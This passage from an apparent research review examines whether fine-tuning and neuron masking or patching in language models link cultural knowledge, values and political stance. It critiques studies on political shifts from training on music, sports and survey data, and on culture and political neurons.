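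Two further sets of music answers, with 150 examples each, were less political. In one, a snobbish enthusiast defends classical music, and in the other, someone argues that all music deserves respect. The classical answers moved the model to the right on three of the ten subjects and to the left on the environment and non-Western politics, with no clear change on the other five. Graham and colleagues point out that a snobbish professor of music has no obvious place on the political spectrum.

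Training on the answers about popular music moved the model to the left on all ten subjects, although rewriting them in an ordinary chatbot's tone made the effect smaller and less consistent. The answers also weren't purely about taste. One argues that gatekeepers use "good taste" to pass off their own preferences as universal, and mentions the decades in which critics denied hip-hop any artistic merit. A reader could easily take this for a left-wing argument about status.

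In the economics data too, the professorial tone of the answers seems to have contributed to the effect along with the opinions. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's usual style, with the same content, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13.

A follow-up experiment used 100 questions about food safety. It trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on plain scientific answers and another on answers with the same accurate content but the tone of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and wholesome food. The wellness model scored as more credulous about health, religion and even architecture. Its score also rose on questions about hobbies, where there was little to be credulous about, so the judge may have been marking the tone itself. A separate test gives more convincing evidence that tone alone can change a model's stance. When users described dangerous delusions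 or plans, such as giving up a necessary treatment, the wellness model scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original and 0.82 for the model trained on plain science.

Developers could produce such shifts by accident. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance, with a slight right-wing or left-wing slant, had about three-quarters of the effect of the main economics sets. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy moved the model left almost as much as the left-leaning economics answers had. The workplace answers take sides on contested matters, including pronouns and compulsory office attendance, but a company might regard them simply as its own policy. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples halved the effect of the left-leaning economics examples and nearly eliminated the effect of the right-leaning ones.

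### Team names and bird names

A cleaner test of taste would train a model on preferences with no reasons or character behind them. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, came close to this. Each training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with just a team. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B was trained to name 99 teams from the American South, and another to name 98 from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

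Both models' political answers changed in much the same way. On nine questions with answers from 0 to 9, both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, which is usually a conservative position, and of abortion, which is usually a liberal one. Both sometimes answered 1 on support for gay marriage, whereas the original model almost always answered 9. They often gave the US immigration enforcement agency 0, whereas the original gave it 5.

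Since the two copies' ratings moved together, their teams' regions can't explain the change. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, because every training example contained a definite preference, while the original model usually said that an AI has no personal views. The change could also be noise. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, and the trained models spread theirs more widely. When Terry asked the trained models to explain their unusual ratings, some gave a coherent defence, but others went off topic or contradicted themselves. One that had rated gay marriage at 1 said that the answer should have been 9. Training another copy on equally definite answers about something like favourite colours would help show whether sport contributed to the change.

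This result fits the suspicion that GPT-4.1 responded more to the character in the music answers than to the music. It doesn't confirm that suspicion, because the two experiments also used different models, training settings and questions. A list of teams may also be too weak an indicator of a person's politics.

In other cases, faint clues about who is speaking can be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. Terry describes an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) in which a model learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved in general as if it came from that century. Bird names are facts about language, with no moral or political content. But hardly anyone uses the old names today, so a whole list of them suggests a nineteenth-century speaker. A list of southern teams doesn't suggest a speaker who opposes abortion as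 clearly, since plenty of southern fans support abortion rights. If models generalise this way, the spread of a change depends less on which construct the training data belong to than on what kind of speaker would have produced them.

### From survey values to general knowledge

Some developers fine-tune models on survey data to make them reflect a society's values. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects what the models know. For each of ten cultures, they trained a small add-on to the model on that culture's World Values Survey answers and reworded versions of them. They then tested each trained model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects such as mathematics and biology.

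The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.38 out of 100 before training and averaged 42.78 across the ten add-ons. Eight of the ten scored below the original model, although Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the result as an improvement. When the training data were in each culture's own language instead of English, the average was 41.61. The base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, fell from 35.05 to an average of 33.57. Its scores varied widely between cultures, with the Bengali add-on scoring 48.67 and the Turkish one 19.74.

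The researchers call this "knowledge interference". Part of it may have nothing to do with knowledge, because a model that knows the answer but replies in the wrong format also loses marks. Their results with other training data show how large this effect can be. They added articles from Wikipedia about each culture and the stories about manners from NormAd:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
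|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia only | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd only | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey and NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Random guessing on a four-option test scores about 25. Lost knowledge alone couldn't bring Gemma's score down to 8, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable. Adilazuarda and colleagues also attribute the low scores after NormAd training to weaker instruction-following. Survey questions have numbered options like MMLU's, so adding these questions to the training data probably helped the models answer in the expected format.

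That explanation works less well for the small decline after survey training alone. In a separate test, which asked whether texts were offensive, survey training cut the Llama model's share of invalid replies from 21.2% to 10.8%. The model may still have had more trouble with MMLU's format, but the researchers don't report whether it did. The simplest conclusion is that survey training slightly lowered one model's scores for unclear reasons. Training on all three sources brought the same model to 52.61, above its original score, so the decline doesn't show that values displace knowledge.

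Whether the training changed the models' values is also uncertain. Adilazuarda and colleagues didn't ask the models for their moral views afterwards. They used the test of offensive language, on which the Llama model's average score fell from 30.00 to 27.98. They also checked whether each add-on was the best one for texts from its own culture:

distinctiveness = average of (score of a culture's own add-on / score of the best add-on for that culture)

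If the Korean add-on scored 30 on Korean texts and the best add-on scored 40, Korea would contribute 0.75 to the overall score, where 1 is perfect. The Llama add-ons trained on survey data scored 0.76, and adding NormAd raised this to 0.89. A Korean add-on that is no better than a Greek one at judging Korean insults hasn't clearly acquired Korean values, although recognising insults is a narrow test of values.

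MMLU also contains little about customs. To test whether values can be separated from cultural knowledge, an experiment would have to train a model on a country's moral opinions, confirm that its stance had changed, and then ask it about weddings and food. It would also need add-ons trained on an equal amount of irrelevant text for comparison, which this study lacked.

### Better predictions, less disagreement

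Survey training can also improve one part of a model's knowledge of values at the expense of another. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others, using respondents from 12 countries. The models read a description of each respondent, about 60 words long, that covered age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and then predicted that person's answers. This task tests what the models know about people's values rather than the models' own stance.

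Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how much of the disagreement among real people survived in the predictions:

spread retained = standard deviation of predicted answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer. The most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. Survey training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but reduced the spread it retained from 0.64 to 0.50. The loss was very uneven across countries, with the trained model retaining between 0.70 and 0.87 in Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, but 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria.

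One survey question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, as did GPT-4o without any survey training, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A researcher who used either model to study attitudes to domestic violence in Kenya would miss that some people there consider it at least sometimes justifiable.

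Even a good forecaster's predictions would lose some spread, as with the demographic profiles that Zhong and colleagues used. Always giving each country's most common answer would produce no spread, yet it would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models. But Ziaei estimates that an ideal forecaster with the same descriptions would retain about 0.31 of the spread on average, and the model's predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya varied less than that.

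Rewarding a model for matching the human distribution did not solve the problem. Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for each answer equal to the share of respondents who gave it. If 60% of Nigerians chose 1, choosing 1 every time brought the highest reward, and the spread the model retained fell to 0.21. Sampling more randomly from the fine-tuned models also had hardly any effect.

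The largest loss of variation came before any survey training. The base version of Llama 3.1, from which Tulu 3 was built, retained 1.22, meaning its predictions varied more than people's answers. After the first stage of training as an assistant, this fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The base model's predictions were equally varied for rich Western countries and for the rest, but after that first stage the model retained 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

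This matters for separation because that stage is meant to teach a model to follow instructions, yet it also changed how the model described Nigerians. Some of the base model's variety was probably random error, since its predictions were off by 1.12 points on average, against 0.93 afterwards. But random error alone wouldn't explain why the model lost so much more variety outside the West.

### Training on facts and measuring ideology

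The remaining experiments begin with factual text. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether teaching a model to prefer true statements also gives it a political lean. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training, on four sets of true and false statements covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia, making 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

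Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The direction varied by topic. The models gave clearly higher scores to left-leaning statements about labour unions, but to right-leaning ones about taxes and the death penalty.

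Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content in the datasets caused the lean. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed what they had found. They also tested whether the models had learned superficial differences in style, such as more frequent use of "not" in false statements. A very simple model that used only three-word sequences showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no such pattern on the other three datasets.

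These checks leave several explanations open. A left-leaning statement about renewable energy might contain more accurate claims than its counterpart, in which case a preference for truth would produce a political lean without any change in values. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing. The experiment also didn't train reward models on an equally neutral goal, such as correct spelling, and Fulay and colleagues say it is still unknown whether other goals would produce the same lean. Pythia is small and old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that removing political content from the training data doesn't guarantee a politically neutral model.

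A recent experiment has a better comparison, although its training text is openly political. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. Grokipedia leans further right in its political content and sources. They used 52,304 articles on political subjects that appear in both encyclopedias.

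They then had each copy debate simulated users about the propositions of the Political Compass Test. The users ranged from the radical left to the radical right, and users of every outlook argued both for and against each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. After five exchanges, other models judged whether the trained model had accepted the user's argument. The table shows how much more often it accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, in percentage points:

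| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Wikipedia | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Grokipedia | −1.2 | 0.1 |

The difference between the two encyclopedias was 14.4 points (before rounding) for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one. Grokipedia essentially removed the models' preference for left-wing users. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the smaller model's preference as reversed, but −1.2 points is too close to zero to support this.

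Training on Wikipedia also reduced the preference for left-wing users, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. Without the Wikipedia copy for comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole change from the original model to Grokipedia, although part of it seems to come from long training on any text about politics.

The training changed how receptive the models were to users with different politics, which isn't quite the same as changing their own ideology. A model could accept more right-wing arguments and still give left-wing answers when nobody was arguing with it. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of facts, because two articles about the same politician may differ in which events they include, how they describe them, which sources they rely on and, occasionally, whether a claim is true. To find out which of these differences affected the models,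 a researcher could train both copies on the same facts in different words, or on different selections of facts in the same neutral style, and then check whether each copy had learned the facts as well as changed its politics.

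## What experiments on neurons show

Fine-tuning changes much of a model at once, so training experiments can't show whether two constructs depend on the same parts of the model. Some researchers test this more directly by finding the internal units that contribute most to one kind of answer, disabling them or replacing their values, and measuring what else changes. If disabling the units behind a model's knowledge of Indian food also changed its answers about whether divorce is acceptable, that knowledge and those answers would be linked in that model.

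### Neurons, masking and patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Much of the addition comes from neurons. A neuron calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and converts it into a single number, its activation. It then adds its own fixed pattern to the list, multiplied by the activation:

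addition to the list = activation 1 × pattern 1 + activation 2 × pattern 2 + …

These neurons are in the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Some researchers also count the units of the attention module, which moves information between tokens. By that count, Google's Gemma-3-12B has about 1.1 million neurons in 48 layers.

A neuron can be active during a question about Diwali without affecting the answer, so researchers test its effect by changing its activation. Masking sets the activation to zero while the model answers. Patching replaces it with one recorded elsewhere, for example in a copy of the model that was trained differently. Masking thousands of neurons might damage any ability, so researchers also mask the same number of randomly chosen neurons and test the model on unrelated subjects.

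Intervention matters because a signal that predicts a model's answer may not control it. Arif and colleagues looked inside models for features that indicate whether a model will resist a user's false statement about a country's customs. Features are recurring combinations of activations that a separate network extracts. They were much better for predicting whether a model would resist than for controlling whether it did.

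### Finding the neurons behind cultural knowledge

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, searched six open-weight models for neurons that support cultural knowledge. Their method has four steps:

1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions from BLEnD about food, sport and work, and scored every neuron on every question:

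   score = activation × change in the correct answer's probability per unit of activation

Each neuron's score estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were masked. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit would raise that probability by 0.03, its score is 0.06. A single calculation gives all the scores, whereas masking a million neurons one at a time would take far too long. The researchers repeated the scoring with the questions deleted, leaving only the options and the instructions, and subtracted the new scores from the originals. This lowers the rank of neurons that merely help a model to pick a letter from a list. They kept the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons, then removed those that scored highly on simple reading exercises about country names, which require no cultural knowledge. In one exercise, a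 man applies for internships in two countries, gets a reply from one of them and works there, and the model must name that country.

Without the last step, masking the selected neurons left Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 unable to do the reading exercises at all, so some of those neurons must have encoded the names of countries instead of facts about them.

In Gemma-3-12B, the method selected 8,087 neurons, about 0.7% of the total. Yamamoto and colleagues masked them and tested the model on BLEnD questions about education, family and holidays, which they had not used for selection. They also tested it on WorldValuesBench, which is based on the World Values Survey. Their prompts told the model that it was a person from a given country and asked it a survey question. The correct answer was the most common one in that country, and near misses earned partial credit. For example, if the most common answer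 was 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model answered 5, it was off by 3 out of a possible 7 and scored 57 out of 100.

Guessing earns 25 on BLEnD but 49.85 on WorldValuesBench, so the raw falls aren't comparable. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that masking removed:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

Gemma-3-12B's BLEnD score fell from 64.22 to 37.93, a loss of 26.29 out of 39.22 points, or 67%. Its WorldValuesBench score fell from 64.08 to 58.46, a loss of 5.62 out of 14.23 points, or 39%. The table gives the same calculation for all six models, along with a test of general common sense.

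| Model | BLEnD | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 → 37.9 (67% lost) | 64.1 → 58.5 (39% lost) | 79.7 → 75.1 (8% lost) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 → 40.0 (59%) | 64.5 → 61.0 (24%) | 80.9 → 79.3 (3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 (74%) | 65.2 → 60.7 (29%) | 81.8 → 75.2 (11%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 (80%) | 64.1 → 51.7 (87%) | 76.7 → 52.0 (44%) |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 (74%) | 65.0 → 66.5 (rose) | 80.4 → 70.6 (16%) |
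| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5 (68%) | 58.0 → 59.2 (rose) | 79.7 → 71.9 (13%) |

### Do the same neurons support knowledge of values?

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons support a broad cultural understanding that includes values. The results are strong on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday customs. On WorldValuesBench, which tests how well models predict national survey answers, masking these neurons lowered scores significantly more than masking random ones in only three models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama). Llama's general common sense also collapsed, so its lower values score may reflect general damage. Only Gemma and Qwen therefore provide clear evidence that the neurons link cultural knowledge to values. In Phi-4 and Falcon3, masking removed about 70% of above-chance performance on everyday customs, but the models still predicted survey answers as well as before.

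Gemma-3-12B's figures of 67% and 39% do not show that its knowledge of customs relies on these neurons more than its knowledge of values does. On CulturalBench, another test of customs, the model lost only 30%, which is closer to the 39% on the test of values than to the 67% on the other test of customs. On BLEnD's short-answer questions in local languages, where guessing earns almost nothing, its score fell by 16%, from 51.1 to 42.8. Some of the neurons probably matter for answering questions in the style of those used to select them, despite the control for format.

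WorldValuesBench may also miss some losses. As in Ramezani and Xu's test, a model could do fairly well by repeating world opinion on each topic, so its score could stay high even if masking had removed its knowledge of Kenya or Iran.

Above all, the model answers for a country, so the test measures its knowledge of that country's values and provides no evidence about the stance the model itself expresses.

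### Everyday facts against etiquette

Another experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues comes closer to testing separation. They used half of the NormAd stories about manners to select a new set of neurons in Gemma-3-12B. They then separately masked each set of neurons, the overlap between the sets, and what remained of each set without the overlap. The table shows how many points scores fell after each intervention.

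| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | NormAd (other half) | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday set | 8,087 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Etiquette set | 7,989 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| In both sets | 1,347 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Everyday set only | 6,740 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Etiquette set only | 6,642 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The researchers argue that cultural knowledge and values are not separable, and that the same neurons can encode both. Their main evidence is that neurons outside the etiquette set still affected the etiquette score. The overlap of 1,347 neurons also supports their argument, because two random sets of the same size would share fewer than 100.

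However, the last row suggests partial separation. Masking the etiquette-only neurons lowered the model's above-chance performance by about 22% on etiquette but only 5% on everyday facts. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that this set contains many irrelevant neurons, since NormAd is a narrower test with fewer examples. But masking it lowered the etiquette score slightly more than masking the everyday-only set did, so at least some of its neurons were relevant. The separation is one-sided, because masking the everyday-only neurons affected performance on both tests.

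On WorldValuesBench, masking the everyday-only neurons lowered the score by 1.8 points and masking the shared ones lowered it by 1.5, but masking both groups together lowered it by 5.6. A model may be able to make up for the loss of one group as long as the other still works, so a small effect from masking a single group doesn't prove that the group has no role.

### Neurons for particular countries

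The neurons above contribute to answers about many cultures. Even the highest-scoring one in Gemma-3-12B raised the probability of the correct answer on only 29% of the questions that the model answered confidently, and those questions covered many topics and countries. This suggests that such neurons hold pieces of information rather than activating cultural reasoning in general.

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for culture-specific neurons, which score much higher for one country than for the rest. Masking the neurons specific to Mexico damaged answers about Mexico most, followed by answers about Spain. One neuron scored high for both Iran and Azerbaijan. On NormAd, the damage was less concentrated in the target country, so these neurons seem to encode facts about a country's everyday life more than its etiquette.

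Yu and colleagues used a different kind of patching and found similar links between neighbouring cultures. They took the internal representation of a model's answer, such as the name of a Greek island, and inserted it into a second prompt that asked for a list of related cultural items. The list indicates what information the model had available when it answered. Items distinctive of China often appeared in the lists for South Korea, and Iranian items in those for Azerbaijan.

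The "entanglement" in their title is therefore between one culture and another, not between knowledge and values. Their patching also reads out information without changing the model's answer to the original question, so *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) calls the method diagnostic rather than interventional.

### Separating culture from language

Text about Iranian customs is often in Persian, so a neuron that seems to respond to Iranian culture may only be responding to the language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to tell the two apart. They measured how often each neuron was active in texts from six cultures, and converted the results into shares *p* that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the shares:

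entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₆ log *p*₆)

A neuron that is active on 40% of the tokens in Iranian texts and 2% of those in texts from each of the other five countries has an entropy of 0.82. A neuron that is equally active for all six countries has the maximum entropy, 1.79. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons. They used the same method on Wikipedia articles to find language neurons, and removed these from the culture neurons of the matching country.

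On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and Namazifard and Galke call these "pure" culture neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking them changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, about 76% as much as masking all the culture neurons did. Perplexity on texts from other cultures hardly changed.

They also report that no neuron was specific to all the cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. Their method makes that result almost inevitable, because a neuron that served every culture equally would have high entropy and be excluded at the start. The result therefore doesn't conflict with a different method's finding of culture-general neurons.

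Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the main result in Gemma-3-12B. They found only 60 pure neurons for Danish culture and 80 for German, and masking them had little effect on perplexity or on three tests of cultural knowledge. They suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. Their failure casts doubt on the result but does not refute it, because they used a version of the model with extra training to follow instructions, whereas the original experiment used the base version. They also asked the knowledge questions in English, the language in which masking had the least effect.

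Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that a question in Chinese activated a larger share of neurons specialised for Chinese when it was about China than when it was about the United States. The activation of neurons that look purely linguistic can therefore depend on a question's cultural subject, which may make language and culture hard to separate.

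Neither side of this dispute tested whether cultural knowledge can be separated from values. Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons using texts that mixed value surveys and moral norms with proverbs, slang, poetry and factual questions, so a neuron could qualify because of any of these.

### Political neurons

Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's views on crime by training it on economics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons behind this kind of spread from one topic to another in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*).

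They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Both copies then processed the same questions and answers, and the researchers measured how far each neuron's activation differed between them:

difference = √(average squared gap between the two copies' activations)

For each topic, the researchers selected the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. Neurons selected for all six topics, about 4.35% of all neurons, were called "general political neurons", and the remaining 0.65% were topic-specific. Because the researchers chose the 5% threshold, it doesn't show how much of a model is devoted to politics. The overlap is more informative, since nearly nine in ten of the selected neurons were the same for every topic.

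Zhang and colleagues tested what the neurons do by recording their activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and patching them into the original as it generated answers. GPT-4o-mini classed each answer as left (−1) or right (+1). Before patching, Llama-3.1-8B averaged −0.78 on race, so about 89% of its answers leaned left. Patching the general neurons moved the model to the right on all topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons moved it mostly on their own topic. The other three models behaved similarly.

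This is causal evidence for a shared component of political stance, which fits Converse's idea of dynamic constraint. It doesn't prove that the neurons are specifically political, because the difference score isn't adjusted for how strongly a neuron usually fires. Neurons with large activations could rank high after any kind of fine-tuning. Comparing two copies of a model that differ in something unrelated to politics, such as how formally they write, would help test this. The test prompts also included an instruction to convey a political leaning subtly, so the experiment doesn't measure what the models would write without it.

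The researchers then tried to stop training on one topic from affecting the others. Their method, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning and trains the rest of the model. They report that it reduced cross-topic shifts by about 20%, which in three of the four models corresponds to a fall of 0.2 on the stance scale. The relative reduction was between 33% and 40% across the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the typical shift on the other topics fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing the same number of random neurons didn't help in Llama, where the shift was 0.69.

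Even so, most of the spread remained, and one result is hard to reconcile with the theory that general neurons carry it. Raising the selection threshold from 5% to 25% froze all the original general neurons and many more, which shouldn't have increased the spread. But after training on crime, Llama's shift on other topics rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a less precise separation of the two types of neurons. Another possibility is that the model learns the new stance differently when it has fewer neurons to adjust.

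Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, intervened not on separate neurons but on a partisan "direction" in Llama 3.1, a fixed pattern across many activations. Tam found this direction using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Removing or amplifying it reversed some of the model's stances, but also changed the style of the answers and led the model to invent authorities. An intervention aimed at stance can therefore also affect factual reliability, though this is different from losing knowledge of a culture.

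### A model's own values and prompted values

Researchers often compare a model's default answers with those it gives under a persona prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether both kinds of answer depend on the same internal mechanisms. They used 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's ten values. Models answered first without any instruction about values, and then with an instruction to hold one of the ten, for example by valuing excitement, novelty and challenge.

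For each value, the researchers took the average activations in answers that expressed it and subtracted the average in answers that didn't. The result is again a direction, and adding it to the model's activations during a new answer should make the model express the value more strongly. They calculated one direction from the default answers and another from the prompted ones, then removed from each the part it shared with the other.

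The table shows how much each direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a questionnaire by Schwartz, averaged over ten values and five languages:

| Direction | Multiple choice, six-point scale | Free answers, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, without the common part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the common part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

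In the multiple-choice version, removing the common part reduced the default direction's effect by almost three-quarters, but the prompted direction's by only about a quarter. In free answers, it reduced both effects by about half. Han and colleagues also found individual neurons aligned with the common part, and amplifying these often increased the expression of values more than amplifying the other neurons did.

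The common part seems to represent the values themselves. When the researchers mapped it for all ten values, similar values were close together, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The part that prompting added was much the same whichever value the prompt named, and it also made the model better at following unrelated instructions, such as using a given grammatical gender in a translation. A persona prompt therefore appears to engage some of the mechanisms behind a model's own stance, along with a general tendency to follow instructions.

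This complicates the masking results on WorldValuesBench, which relies on persona prompts. A lower score on that benchmark could mean that a model has lost information about a country or that it plays the assigned role less well. But Han and colleagues told models to hold a value, not to report how common it is in India, so their experiment compares two ways of expressing a stance and does not test knowledge of values. To guard against general damage, they chose the strongest setting that lowered the model's MMLU score by less than five points. Expressed values could therefore change considerably with a limited loss of academic knowledge.

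Moral judgments also share neurons with judgments about other norms. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared acceptable and unacceptable versions of the same behaviour and identified the 25 neurons in each layer that changed most consistently between them when the norm was not a moral one. With one form of prompt, removing these neurons weakened the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable for both moral and other norms in 10 of 14 models. In eight of the ten, it also weakened a similar contrast in purely descriptive sentences. Only a small part of the effect was specific to morality.

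### Early layers and late layers

The cultural neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found are mostly in a model's early to middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B, nearly half of them are in seven of the 48 layers, all in the first third of the model. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar location in models that process images as well as text. The political neurons are mostly in late layers, close to the model's output. One possible explanation is that models retrieve facts about a culture early and add a stance late.

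The evidence doesn't justify this conclusion yet, because where culture neurons are found depends heavily on how researchers score them. When Yamamoto and colleagues averaged a neuron's scores over all the words in a question instead of taking the highest, the selected neurons were mainly in the very early and very late layers. Masking them barely affected the model, so taking the highest score was better at finding neurons with a causal role. Namazifard and Galke, who selected neurons by how often they were active, found culture neurons in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues also relied on activations, so if activations tend to be larger in the upper layers, their scores would be higher for neurons there whatever the subject.

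The tasks also differ. Choosing the right snack from a list mainly requires recall, while writing a short political answer requires choosing many words, some of which express an attitude. Differences between models matter less, because both teams tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found the same contrast in location. But Han and colleagues could change expressed values most easily in the middle layers, which doesn't fit the idea that stance arises only near the top.

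Even if two sets of neurons were reliably found in different layers, that wouldn't establish that they work separately. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so a model's answer about dowry could depend on facts retrieved in much earlier layers. Two sets of neurons in the same layer could still work independently.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a study that masks neurons for cultural knowledge and then measures the model's own moral or political stance, or that alters stance neurons and then tests cultural knowledge. The comparison of everyday facts with etiquette is the closest, but both tests have answer keys about named countries, so neither measures the model's own stance.

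The missing experiment could ask a single model three sets of related questions, on Indian wedding customs, Indian opinion on divorce and the model's own view of divorce. Researchers would score neurons in the same way for all three sets. Questions about the model's own view have no correct answer, so for these the score would measure how much a neuron shifts the model towards "wrong" or "not wrong".

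They would then mask each set of neurons and give the model all three tests, and repeat this with random neurons from the same layers for comparison. Masking might only make the answers noisier, so they should also patch in activations from two copies of the model, one trained to condemn divorce and the other to defend it. They could then check that the two patches move the answers in opposite directions.

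If stance and knowledge were separable in the model, patching could change its stance on divorce without affecting its answers about India, and masking the neurons for customs would damage its answers about weddings without changing its stance on divorce. Showing separability would require both results, because either one alone could occur if one test were less sensitive than the other.

Studies on related subjects have run into some of the practical problems. *Value Entanglement* (2026) removed a direction for moral goodness to see whether a model's ratings of other kinds of good changed. Removing it gave unreliable results, so the study reversed it instead, which pushes the model towards the opposite judgment and is a stronger intervention than masking. *GKnow* (2026) examined whether a model's factual knowledge of gender can be separated from its gender stereotypes, a problem similar to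 separating culture from stance. Masking the neurons that appeared only for stereotypes was not enough to change the model's final predictions. If masking neurons selected only for stance had equally little effect, finding that cultural knowledge was unchanged would be weak evidence that the two are separate. Researchers would first have to confirm that each set of neurons clearly changes the answers it was chosen for.
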